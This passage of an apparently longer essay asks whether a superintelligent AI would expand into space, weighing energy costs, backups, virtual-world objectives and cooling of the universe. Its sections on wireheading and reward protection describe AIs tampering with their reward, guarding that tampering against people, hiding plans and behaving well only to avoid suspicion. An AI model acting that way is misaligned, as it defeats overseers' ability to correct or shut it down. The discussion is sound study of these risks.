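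In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum suggest that we see no aliens because exponential or faster growth may not be sustainable for intelligent civilisations. They point out that some human populations have grown slowly without being any less intelligent, and that world population growth is now slowing. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) develops the idea for the environmental humanities, treating it as a challenge to assumptions that astronomers have drawn from humans, the only intelligent species they know.

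Simple arithmetic supports the view that exponential growth can't continue indefinitely. Suppose a civilisation starts by using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth and increases its energy use by 1% a year. It would need the Sun's whole output after about 2,200 years, and the output of 100 billion Suns about 2,500 years after that. The Galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so even at the speed of light the civilisation couldn't reach most of those stars in time to sustain its growth.

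A civilisation could keep expanding without growing exponentially, for example by settling one new star every thousand years. Haqq-Misra and Baum's hypothesis allows for this slower growth, and also for civilisations that spread quickly across the Galaxy and then collapse. An ASI that took their warning seriously might therefore expand slowly and carefully.

A related hypothesis, proposed by Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett in 2022, starts from research on cities, whose energy use and productivity grow faster than their populations. Growth of this kind leads to a crisis unless some innovation postpones it, and each crisis arrives sooner than the last. Wong and Bartlett suggest that a planet-wide civilisation would eventually face crises faster than it could innovate. It would then either collapse, which they call burnout, or avoid this by putting stability and well-being ahead of growth.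 In the second case it would no longer aim to expand into space.

An ASI might innovate much faster than people do, and nobody knows whether its energy use would grow as a city's does. It might also be less able than a human society to change direction. People can decide to value growth less, but an AI whose objective is to compute decimals of pi would treat a new interest in well-being as a threat to that objective. If Wong and Bartlett are right about the crises, such an AI might plan around them, or it might burn out.

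### Backups

Ivliev accepts that a rational AI would reject an empire built for prestige, but asks why it would refuse to make backups. An asteroid, a war or a fault in its own software could destroy a civilisation in one place. Probes at other stars could preserve its knowledge, the genomes of its living things and some working computers. They could also study nearby planets with life and keep future options open.

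His argument applies to civilisations that can maintain and extend their industry in space with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity might reach this point in 50 to 200 years, and says that nobody can predict the date with confidence. For such a civilisation, backups are rational if

$$pV > c$$

where *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation with no backups, *V* is the value it places on its survival and on preserving its knowledge and living heritage, and *c* is the share of its energy budget that the backups cost.

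Sending probes to other stars could take a tiny share of a civilisation's energy. A probe of 10 kilograms travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours. A civilisation that used 10¹⁶ watts, the low end of Ivliev's range, could launch one probe a year with about one part in 7 billion of its energy. Within 10,000 years it could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. Even if building and accelerating the probes took a thousand times their kinetic energy, the launches would use only about one part in 7 million of the civilisation's energy.

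Ivliev concludes that a civilisation should make backups unless it faces no risk at all or places no long-term value on its survival. However, the inequality leaves out some important things. It compares a value with a share of an energy budget, so it needs to include what that budget is worth. It also assumes that backups would always work and never do any harm. A fuller version would be

$$(pr - h)V > cW$$

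where *r* is the share of catastrophes that the backups would protect against, *h* is the chance per billion years that the backups would cause a catastrophe of their own, and *W* is what the whole energy budget is worth to the civilisation.

If *p* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.5, backups remove a 5% risk. The energy they use hardly matters, but if there is a 6% chance that some probes will develop different goals and return as enemies, a civilisation that cares a great deal about its survival should stay at home. Ivliev recognises that uncontrolled copying is dangerous and proposes regular checks on the probes and a way to shut each one down. That would reduce *h*, though perhaps not enough, because a message to a probe 50 light years away takes a century to get a reply.

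A more basic problem is that *V* might be zero for the climate AI. If the Earth were destroyed, an archive at Alpha Centauri would do nothing for the Earth's climate, so an AI that cared only about that climate wouldn't value the archive. It would still want to survive disasters that destroyed its computers but spared the planet, since it could then go back to work. A backup on the Moon would be far more useful for this than one at another star, because it could take over within seconds.

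Ivliev acknowledges that what is rational depends on an agent's goals, and he describes the rejection of long-term survival as a coherent but unusual set of values. Such values would surely be unusual among living things, whose ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, but they could be quite common among machines, because designers can choose objectives unrelated to a machine's own survival. Ivliev's argument also requires only some civilisations to want backups, since one old civilisation could send probes to a large region over millions of years. The argument is therefore much more useful for predicting what we should find in a galaxy with many civilisations than for predicting what a particular ASI would do.

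### Living with an Earth-bound ASI

An ASI that takes all its resources from the Earth competes directly with people for the planet they live on. One that expands into space can also get resources elsewhere, so it needs less goodwill to leave people alone. People might still hope that an ASI would stay on Earth, because a machine that spreads through the Galaxy sounds more frightening.

An ASI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't hand over the money without a reason.

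An ASI that relied on the sunlight reaching the Earth would lose a tenth of its energy if it left people a tenth of that sunlight for farms, forests and towns. That share is about 220 million times as large as the one in Yudkowsky's example. An ASI that cared only slightly about people might give up the share in Yudkowsky's example but not a tenth of its energy.

Perhaps people could get their share by trading with the AI. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, but its advantage is greater for buns. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it saves one hour of work and Sylvania saves five.

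However, this calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist, and Freedonia might gain even more by taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky compares people to horses after the arrival of the car, when a horse's work was sometimes worth less than the hay it ate. An ASI would probably produce far more with a field or a square kilometre of sunlight than people could, so trade alone wouldn't give it a reason to leave those resources to them.

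The outcome could be very different if the AI's objective includes people. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 220,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Feeding them by ordinary farming takes much more sunlight, because crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them. Still, an AI with this objective could look after everyone without leaving the planet.

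The climate AI's instruction doesn't mention people. People burn fuel and clear forests, which makes the temperature harder to control, so the AI might treat them mainly as a source of disturbance. A better instruction would be to maintain a climate in which people and other living things can flourish, while leaving people free to decide how they live. An ASI with this objective could be very good to live alongside, especially if it did its heavy work away from the Earth. If a rule against leaving the Earth prevented it from building a sunshade, it might try to get the same cooling from mirrors on the ground, which would have to cover about a tenth of the world's land.

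## Objectives fulfilled in virtual worlds

Another AI might care only about what happens inside computers, so that no planet or star mattered to it for its own sake. It might seem certain to stay at home, but "retreat into virtual worlds" can mean at least three different objectives:

- One excellent world: the AI wants a single simulated world to go as well as possible.
- Many worlds: it wants to run as many simulated worlds or minds as it can.
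- Reward: it wants the highest possible reading on its own reward signal, the number that tells it how well it is doing.

Suppose that one simulated world needs a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The sunlight that reaches the Earth could run at most 175 million such worlds. The Sun's whole output could run about 380 million billion, or 2.2 billion times as many. An AI that wants many worlds could use all of that output. If it wants one excellent world, it needs only a single reactor and perhaps a few spares. An AI that wants a high reward needs only enough electricity to keep one number at its maximum, plus whatever it takes to stop anybody from changing that number.

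Building one excellent world is a modest objective only if the AI would consider some world good enough. Suppose it instead wants its world to be as detailed as possible, and simulates the weather by dividing the air into cells. Halving the width of each cell gives eight times as many cells and requires time steps half as long, so the work increases sixteenfold. With 2.2 billion times as much power, the AI could shrink cells a kilometre wide to just under five metres. If it cared about that extra detail, it would have a reason to use all of the Sun's power for one world.

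### Virtual minds as a reason to expand

Bostrom worked out how many minds the nearby universe could support in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. He cites an estimate that a computer built around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and takes 10¹⁷ operations a second as a typical figure for a human brain. The number of minds that could run at the same time is then

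$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster prevents 10³⁸ possible lives. Bostrom also estimates that the supercluster could hold only 10²³ biological people, at ten billion for each star. To anyone who wants as many minds as possible, a star is therefore about a million billion times more useful for running virtual minds than for supporting biological people.

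Bostrom was writing about what utilitarians should want, and he didn't claim that an AI would want the same. But an AI with the many-worlds objective would do much the same calculation, and would also have to decide how quickly to expand. Bostrom argues that safety matters far more than speed. If the stars will be useful for at least a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses at most 1% of the total value, so it would be worth accepting to raise the chance of success by one percentage point. An AI that followed this reasoning might spend a very long time testing its probes at home, and seem uninterested in expanding until it launched them.

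All of this depends on the AI's objective being total happiness, summed across minds. An AI maximising average happiness could make one mind as happy as possible and stop, because a second, equally happy mind wouldn't raise the average.

The inhabitants of a simulated world might also have their own objectives. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a virtual society whose members compete for computing power. Natural selection favours those who want more of it, as it would favour probes that copied themselves faster, and the society soon uses up whatever resources it has. So if an AI wanted only one excellent world, but let its inhabitants reproduce and compete freely, they could demand more and more machines. Hutter allows that a world with a single inhabitant, or one so well regulated that it resembles a single mind, could be quite different and more peaceful.

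### Inward and outward growth

Computing power can grow in two directions. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer. This stops when the matter has become "computronium", the best possible computer for its mass. In an outward explosion, computers stay equally efficient but take up more and more matter. This stops when no usable matter remains within reach, whether that means the Earth, the Galaxy or the universe. Hutter notes that computing power is now growing in both directions, since people are building more computers as well as faster ones.

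People living near an inward explosion would soon be unable to follow what was happening, which Hutter compares to watching a black hole from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, the machines would compete with them for resources. People could try to flee, but the machines might eventually spread at close to the speed of light.

Hutter thinks that expansion usually happens where it is easiest, which is one reason people now explore virtual worlds more than new real ones. Exploring space is expensive, and a designer can make a virtual world as interesting as she likes. An AI might grow inward first for the same reason. But if its computers started out a trillion times less efficient than computronium and doubled in efficiency every two years, they would reach that limit in about 80 years. An AI that still wanted more computing power would then have to grow outward.

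If the objective is one excellent virtual world, extra speed may add no value. Hutter points out that if a computer speeds up a virtual world and its inhabitants by the same amount, the inhabitants notice no difference, except that the outside world seems to slow down. An AI could also run its world a million times more slowly, on much less power, and life inside would feel just as full. However, the world would be exposed to asteroids and other outside dangers for a million times longer during each simulated year.

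### The transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart thinks that inward growth wins everywhere. His argument in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) starts from biology. Much of evolution is unpredictable, but the development of an organism follows a few reliable paths, which is why identical twins end up so alike. Smart proposes that civilisations develop along a similar path:

1. They do more and more with less space, time, energy and matter, moving into what he calls "inner space".
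2. Their computing becomes so dense that they approach the conditions of a black hole, which Smart considers the natural end point for advanced intelligence.
3. They disappear from view. Their radio and television signals stop, and later so does any visible sign of life on their planets.

Scientific American's *Black Hole Computers* (2004) explains that, to a physicist, every physical system processes information, even a rock, which makes the idea of a black hole as a computer less odd. Smart lists other attractions of black holes, including energy, travel into the future and a way for civilisations to merge. In Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he writes that black-hole-like domains might connect a civilisation "instantly" with all the others that had made the same move. He attributes this to speculation by a few astrophysicists, so it is a weak basis for predicting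 what an ASI would do.

More efficient computers also don't remove an AI's demand for energy. If it wants a fixed number of simulated worlds, making its computers a hundred times more efficient cuts the energy it needs to a hundredth. If it wants as many as possible, the same improvement makes each unit of energy a hundred times more valuable to it, which could even cause it to expand. The AI that wanted decimals of pi took no sunlight to compute them when taking each unit reduced its utility by 0.001 and the extra decimals added only 0.0001. With computers a hundred times more efficient, the decimals from each unit would add 0.01, and the AI would take the whole Sun.

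Compressing a computer can't increase its speed indefinitely, because quantum mechanics limits how many operations it can perform each second in proportion to its energy, and therefore to its mass. A kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, whether it was the size of a laptop or had collapsed into a black hole. A civilisation that had moved into a black hole would therefore still have a reason to bring in more matter if it wanted more computing.

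Smart's hypothesis also depends on every civilisation behaving the same way. He predicts that signals should cease "without exception" as civilisations mature, and calls those that stay in ordinary space "developmental failures", which he expects to be very rare. But with enough civilisations, even a very rare exception may occur. If each of 10,000 civilisations independently had a 99.9% chance of turning inward, the chance that they all did would be about one in 22,000. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) calculates that civilisations from millions of galaxies could have reached us by now, so there may have been many chances for an exception.

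The comparison with biology is weakest here. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection removed most of the ones that didn't. Smart suggests that black holes might produce new universes, which would allow a kind of selection among universes too, but nobody has observed this.

Smart proposes two tests. Astronomers could look for signals that reliably stop, and for a ring in the inner part of the Galaxy's habitable zone where planets with signs of life are unusually scarce. The first test is ambiguous, because a civilisation that destroyed itself would also stop sending signals.

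For a single ASI, Smart's hypothesis has the same weakness as Popov's argument. An AI that valued flags on planets for their own sake would gain nothing by moving into a black hole, no matter how well black holes compute.

### The delusion box

An AI that wants reward might get it by changing its own reward signal instead of the outside world. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the animals stimulate themselves. In Omohundro's account of such experiments, the rats refused food and sex and kept pressing the button. Researchers call the corresponding behaviour in an AI "wireheading". *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats it as a special case of reward hacking. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it collects could hack its reward by emptying its bin on the floor and collecting the rubbish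 again, while its points counter stayed accurate. It would be wireheading if it changed the counter itself.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to replace what it observes with anything it likes. They asked which of four idealised agents would use it:

| Agent | What it wants | Does it use the box? |
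|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | High reward | Yes, to set its reward permanently to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal | Yes, to show itself those observations as soon as possible |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Yes, to make its observations completely predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many theories about the world as it can | Not consistently, because the box hides the world from it |

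The reinforcement-learning agent has to decide whether to try the box before it is certain that the box works. Let *P* be the probability that it does, and let *r̄* be the average reward the agent would get without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Ring and Orseau generously assume that if there is no working box, the agent could get a perfect reward by behaving normally. It will then use the box once

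$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad \text{or} \quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

An agent that averages 0.5 will use the box by the time it is more than 67% sure the box works. If it averages 0.9, it might wait until it is 91% sure, because it has less to gain.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, in effect making the agent mortal. The reinforcement-learning agent already receives the maximum reward, so it can lose reward only if its code is changed. They argue that under reasonable conditions it behaves exactly like an agent that seeks only to survive. It can still see the world, because it needs to falsify only its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because they must blind themselves to use the box and then can't watch for danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating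 threats or negotiating.

These three strategies would affect expansion very differently. An agent that hides might settle under the surface of a distant moon, while one that eliminates threats might want to control every star from which a threat could come. The goal of survival can also make an agent timid. Ring and Orseau describe a survival agent that loses its code for a moment whenever it takes a certain action. It eventually stops taking that action for good, even if the action has since become harmless. If that action were launching a probe, the agent would not expand into space.

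They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, because it is the only one of the four that does what its designers intended. It also has the most obvious reason to explore the Galaxy, as it could learn something from every new star. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and their agents run on an infinitely fast computer. So the analysis shows what these objectives would favour in the ideal case, but doesn't establish that a real ASI would act this way.

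### Protecting the reward

An AI's developers might want it to make the world better and use reward to tell it when it has succeeded. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that the AI could never be sure from what it observes that this is what reward means. They imagine a box that displays a number for how good the world is, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the AI as reward. Everything the AI has seen fits both the theory that the number on the box matters and the theory that only the camera's reading matters. The AI can test this by putting a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned that it can ignore the box and the world.

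The AI would then have good reason to protect its piece of paper. People might remove it, switch off the computer or repair the camera, and the AI could always use a little more energy to make that less likely. Cohen and Hutter write in The Decoder that humanity probably couldn't survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control of all existing infrastructure. The AI would also have a reason to hide its plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI that expected to tamper with its reward one day might behave well beforehand only to avoid suspicion.

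How far this AI would expand depends heavily on how far ahead it counts its reward. Suppose it can get at most 1 unit of reward a year, and each year there is some risk that it loses control for good. The table shows the total it can expect:

| Yearly risk of losing control | Counting every future year | Counting only the next thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 million | 999.5 |
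| One in a billion | 1 billion | 999.9995 |
| One in a trillion | 1 trillion | 999.9999995 |

An AI that counts every future year gains more from each improvement in safety than from the one before, whereas the red-car AI gained only a tenth as much from each extra nine. The AI that counts every year would take other stars if that made it any safer, and it would eventually need to outlive the Sun. An AI that counts only the next thousand years gains about half a unit from the first improvement and almost nothing from the next, so a slight drawback would stop it expanding. In reinforcement learning, developers usually choose how strongly training discounts later reward, although the trained AI might end up with a different time horizon.

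Very little of the energy would go to the reward itself. If the AI could store all the energy that the Sun emits in one second, it could run a one-watt computer for about 12 billion billion years. This assumes that the reward has a maximum. If the AI instead wants the largest number its memory can hold, each extra bit of memory doubles that number, so it would want to turn as much matter as possible into memory.

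The AI might also count the reward of its copies. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) mentions that a wireheading AI might do best by running many copies of itself at high speed, but takes no position on whether this would happen. An AI with this aim would want computers just as much as one that wanted many simulated minds.

Giving an AI its own territory in space might not settle its conflict with people. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) points out that an AI's incentive to control its feedback is separate from any wish for more physical resources. If people on Earth could still change its reward by radio, even an AI with an asteroid belt to itself would have a reason to stop them. It might come back to take over the transmitter, or cut the link and leave.

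### Whether an AI would avoid wireheading

Omohundro thinks that whether a system would tamper with its own measure of success depends on exactly what its utility function scores. A chess robot might have an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function scores that number, the robot will stop playing and increase the number directly. If the function scores actual games won, the robot will see that increasing the number wins no games and reject the idea as a waste of time. Omohundro therefore expects almost all advanced systems to guard their utility measurements against corruption.

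Tomasik (2014) similarly thinks that many agents wouldn't fake their rewards, because some are too simple to discover how and others are clever enough to see that doing so would be bad by their present values. He calls this speculative and says experience with real AIs may prove it wrong. People don't always protect their values so carefully. *AI prediction case study 5* uses people as possible counterexamples to Omohundro's general claim, since they could have the same motives as an AI but don't maximise expected utility and sometimes avoid becoming more rational.

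Cohen's and Omohundro's arguments are largely compatible. Omohundro's robot resists temptation because it already cares about actual games of chess. Cohen and colleagues ask how it could have come to care about them if reward was the only evidence of what its designers wanted. Their argument also assumes, among other things, that the AI isn't strongly inclined to favour the intended reading and that it would lose little by testing the alternative.

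A more basic objection is that training on reward may not produce an AI that wants reward. Alexander Turner argues that reward reinforces whatever thinking led to it, much as a dog that gets biscuits for fetching may come to love fetching. If the AI never tampered with its reward during training, nothing reinforced a wish to tamper. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen discusses whether models aim at reward. Turner's objection seems strong against the claim that every trained AI would wirehead, but it doesn't rule out an AI that learns to think about its reward and plans accordingly.

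Hutter has made two predictions that seem to conflict. In 2012 he thought that a pure reward maximiser probably wouldn't hack its reward system, because this would be like taking drugs and would lead to an early death. Ten years later he coauthored an argument that an advanced agent would intervene in its reward. The predictions are compatible if the agent in the later argument can keep itself alive, which is its purpose in taking resources.

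Designers can make wireheading less attractive in several ways. Bill Hibbard proposed calculating utility from the AI's model of the world instead of from its raw observations, so that covering a camera would change what the AI sees but not what it thinks has happened. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he notes that this needs an accurate model, but that an AI without one would have simpler problems, just as he might shoot himself if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

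In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose that the AI treat reward as evidence about what it should value, much as a pupil treats marks as evidence of what the teacher wants. They also limit the AI's actions in a way that removes the incentive to tamper, without requiring designers to list every form of tampering. The agent in the 2020 work on pessimism instead judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible theories predicts. One such theory is that reward depends on satisfying the operators. Tampering wouldn't satisfy them, so the agent doesn't even try the experiment with the piece of paper.

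These remedies could make an AI more likely to expand. An AI that wanted only a score with a fixed maximum, and only for the next thousand years, would have little reason to expand into space. If its designers taught it to care about actual chess games instead, it could always use more computers to play more games, and would need a star's worth of energy to play as many as it wanted.

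## What distance costs a superintelligence

A chess-playing AI that wanted a star's worth of energy could get it from the Sun. Other stars are much further away. Reaching them would take energy and time, and the AI would lose some control over whatever it sent. The energy needed is the smallest of these three drawbacks.

### The price of leaving

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated what it would take to go from a small mine on Mercury to probes bound for every galaxy within reach. The mine starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. A tenth of their power launches rock into space, and the rest is used to break up and process the rock or is lost as waste. Factories turn half of the rock into thin mirrors and collectors, which orbit the Sun and beam power back to the mine. Each batch takes five years.

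On these figures, one square kilometre of collectors supplies enough power to build more than 600 others in five years, and six such rounds are enough to surround the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four. The size of the first mine hardly matters, because an AI that began with a thousandth of the panels would need only about five more years.

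The part of each probe that copies itself has a mass of 30 grams. They base this on acorns, which weigh about a gram and can build an oak tree. An electromagnetic gun or a laser gives the probe its speed, so it carries fuel only for braking when it arrives:

| How the probe brakes | Mass at launch | Speed | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time the collectors need to power every launch |
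|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% of light speed | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% of light speed | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% of light speed | 4.1 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The probe in the last row relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it almost to rest relative to a sufficiently distant galaxy. The times assume that the collectors turn a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that the launcher loses half of that power.

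Launching a single 35-tonne probe would take the Sun's entire output for about eight millionths of a second. An AI that had only the sunlight reaching the Earth would need all of it for more than four and a half hours to launch the same probe, and for about 120,000 years to launch the whole fission fleet. How long a launch takes therefore depends much more on the collectors than on the design of the probe.

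Some of the assumptions behind these figures are fragile. Armstrong and Sandberg think the weakest are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies. A rocket that must shed a speed *v* and arrive with mass *m₁* needs a starting mass of

$$m_0 = m_1 \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}{u/c}\right)$$

where *c* is the speed of light and *u* is the rocket's effective exhaust speed, about 4% of light speed for fission. Because of the exponential, a slightly worse rocket can need vastly more fuel. If the fission reaction released half as much energy from its fuel, the starting mass would rise from about 31 tonnes to 9,600 tonnes. For a probe that only had to brake from a tenth of light speed, the same change would raise it from 0.4 kg to 1.1 kg. No working reactor could be that small, but the comparison shows that the assumption matters much more for distant galaxies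 than for the nearest stars.

At 99% of light speed, a grain of dust weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit an unshielded probe with the force of a hand grenade. By one estimate, about 31 probes, rounded up to 40, would have to set out for the most distant galaxy for one to arrive. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, each such galaxy would require 31 to the power of ten probes, or several hundred trillion.

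Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw rock, and a 30-gram replicator may be far too optimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a 500-tonne replicator, based on a detailed design from 1980. The collectors would need between about 750 and 11,400 years to supply the energy to send replicators of that size to every reachable galaxy. Sending one to a single star, on a suitably large fission rocket, would still need only about two minutes of the collectors' output. An AI that could build a replicator would therefore probably have enough energy to send it to at least one star.

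### Signals and the size of a mind

No known method sends a signal faster than light. If an AI thinks a million times faster than a person, each delay feels a million times longer to it:

| Journey, one way | Delay | Delay as the fast mind experiences it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through the Earth | 43 milliseconds | 12 hours |
| The Sun to the Earth | 499 seconds | 16 years |
| The Sun to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star | 4.24 years | 4.24 million years |

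A reply takes as long to travel back as the message took to arrive. Two people can talk comfortably on the telephone with a delay of a fifth of a second, in which light travels 60,000 kilometres. If the parts of a mind running a million times faster needed to respond to each other that quickly by its own clock, the whole mind would have to fit into about 60 metres.

Ćirković lists delay, limited bandwidth and noise among the reasons growing beyond a certain size would make a civilisation less efficient. Ćirković and Bradbury (2006), in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, add that it may be very hard to separate one intelligent part of a sufficiently complex intelligence from the rest by any distance large enough for delay to matter. They expect such an intelligence to gain nothing from scattering pieces of itself over the Galaxy.

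That is a good argument about a single, tightly connected mind, but an AI's objective might not require one. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, distinguish between work that can go on in many places at once and work where every part must be up to date before the next step. An AI that wants many happy simulated minds can run them at separate stars without any need for communication between them, but if it wants one world in which everybody can talk to everybody else, it would do better to keep its computers close together.

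A mind could also be large if it thought slowly. If half of it were at the Sun and half at the Earth, and it ran about 2,500 times slower than a person, it would experience the signal delay between them as a fifth of a second. An AI's stores of matter don't have to be part of its mind. An AI that fitted into one building could still own an asteroid belt, and it would lose little if a shipment of iron took twenty years to arrive.

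### Better computers or more stars

An AI that wants more computing power could improve the computers it already has. Jacob Cannell argues in *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence* that this gives much better returns than travel. An interstellar expedition might take hundreds of years to double the AI's resources, and the probe might break down on the way or arrive to find that somebody else already owned the star. Better computers at home would double the AI's abilities far sooner, using a tiny fraction of the energy.

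At a tenth of light speed, a probe would take 42 years to reach the nearest star. If that star were as bright as the Sun, it could at best double the AI's supply of energy. In those 42 years, the AI's computers at home would become two million times faster if they doubled in speed every two years.

But like Hutter's inward explosion, this growth has to end. *The future of growth* (Vinding 2017) collects several estimates of when. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer whose performance doubled every two years would reach the limits of physics in about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that no civilisation could keep up this pace for more than 600 years, even if it spread through space at the speed of light. Practical limits would probably come much earlier. Cannell accepts that space travel would make sense once this kind of growth had ended, so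 his argument gives an AI a reason to delay expansion by a few centuries at most. John Smart's transcension hypothesis, which also predicts inward growth, makes a much stronger claim.

Even a delay may be unnecessary, because designs can travel by radio. Suppose an AI sends a simple factory to Proxima Centauri and then transmits each new computer design to it. The computers there would be 4.24 years out of date. If computer speeds doubled every two years, they would run at about a quarter of the speed of those at home, and they would catch up when progress stopped. Getting them would use very little of the AI's energy at home.

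A 42-year flight would feel like 42 million years to a fast mind, but that might not make it impatient. A reader of Cannell's article objected that thinking faster needn't mean caring less about the future, and Cannell himself says his case rests on economics, not impatience. Sandberg and colleagues point out that an advanced mind might pause itself, so that it experienced the wait as an instant.

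A star running out of fuel would not force an AI to leave either. Ćirković notes that fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into energy, and that the gravity of the dead star left behind offers at least ten times as much. His 2009 review, *Fermi's Paradox*, quotes the astronomer Martin Beech's view that a civilisation able to re-engineer its own star would explore "by choice rather than by necessitated practicality". This removes one of the few reasons an AI that only wants to keep a garden tidy would have to leave, though an AI with an open-ended objective would choose to leave anyway.

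### Landauer's limit

Distance might also be worth paying for if it led somewhere cold. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum price. To erase one bit, a computer sets a memory cell to 0 whether it previously held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states of the cell become one. The laws of physics don't allow the difference between them to vanish, so it has to pass into the surroundings, normally as heat. If the surroundings have a temperature *T*, measured in kelvins above absolute zero, the energy needed is at least

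$$E = kT \ln 2$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

| Temperature | Least energy to erase one bit | Bits erased per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K, a warm room | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 3.5 × 10²⁰ |
| 3 K, roughly that of empty space | 2.87 × 10⁻²³ joules | 3.5 × 10²² |

At a hundredth of the temperature, the same energy erases a hundred times as many bits.

A computer can avoid much of this energy use by not erasing anything. If it adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7, it has lost the original numbers, because 7 could also have come from 2 and 5. It could instead keep all its working, copy out the answer, and then run the calculation backwards until its memory is as it was at the start. In principle, this reversible computing has no minimum energy per step. Sandberg and colleagues argue that even a civilisation at the limits of physics would still have to erase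 some bits to clear new memory and correct errors.

### Waiting for the universe to cool

Faint radiation left over from the early universe keeps space at about 3 K, and this radiation cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will approach a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K after 1.4 trillion years. By Landauer's formula, a joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. If the Earth's mass were converted to energy and used at that time, it would power more computing than converting the whole observable universe to energy would today.

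They therefore suggest that advanced civilisations might be aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Such a civilisation would expand quickly, take control of a large region, and then shut down almost everything until the universe was cold enough. It would leave machines running to stop anyone else from using up its matter in the meantime.

The full factor of 10³⁰ would be hard to achieve. Near the final temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need about 100 million billion years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Sandberg and colleagues mention 10⁻⁸ K as another sensible temperature at which to wake up, since below it quantum effects rather than heat cause most errors. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, and waiting until then would multiply the computing from each joule by roughly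 270 million.

An AI that plans to wait before using resources still has no reason to postpone gathering them. The expansion of the universe is carrying other galaxies away, and in roughly 100 billion years our local group of galaxies will be completely cut off from the rest. An AI that waited 270 billion years to send out its first probe would find almost everything out of reach, and a rival might have taken whatever was left.

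Waiting also multiplies the gain from travelling. According to Sandberg and colleagues, probes at 99% of light speed could reach about 70,000 times as much mass as one supercluster holds. If each kilogram will eventually provide 270 million times as much computing, an AI with an open-ended objective has more reason to claim that mass while it can. An AI that needed its parts to stay in contact could use only some of this matter, because the most distant galaxies would soon be unable to send anything back.

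An AI with a satiable objective might not need to expand. Suppose it wanted to do a fixed amount of computing, a million times more than the Solar System's energy would allow at today's temperature. It could travel to other stars, or stay at home and wait for the universe to cool. Sandberg and colleagues say in a footnote that civilisations that stay at home might be common, but they warn that this is risky if there are expansive neighbours.

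### The rebuttal

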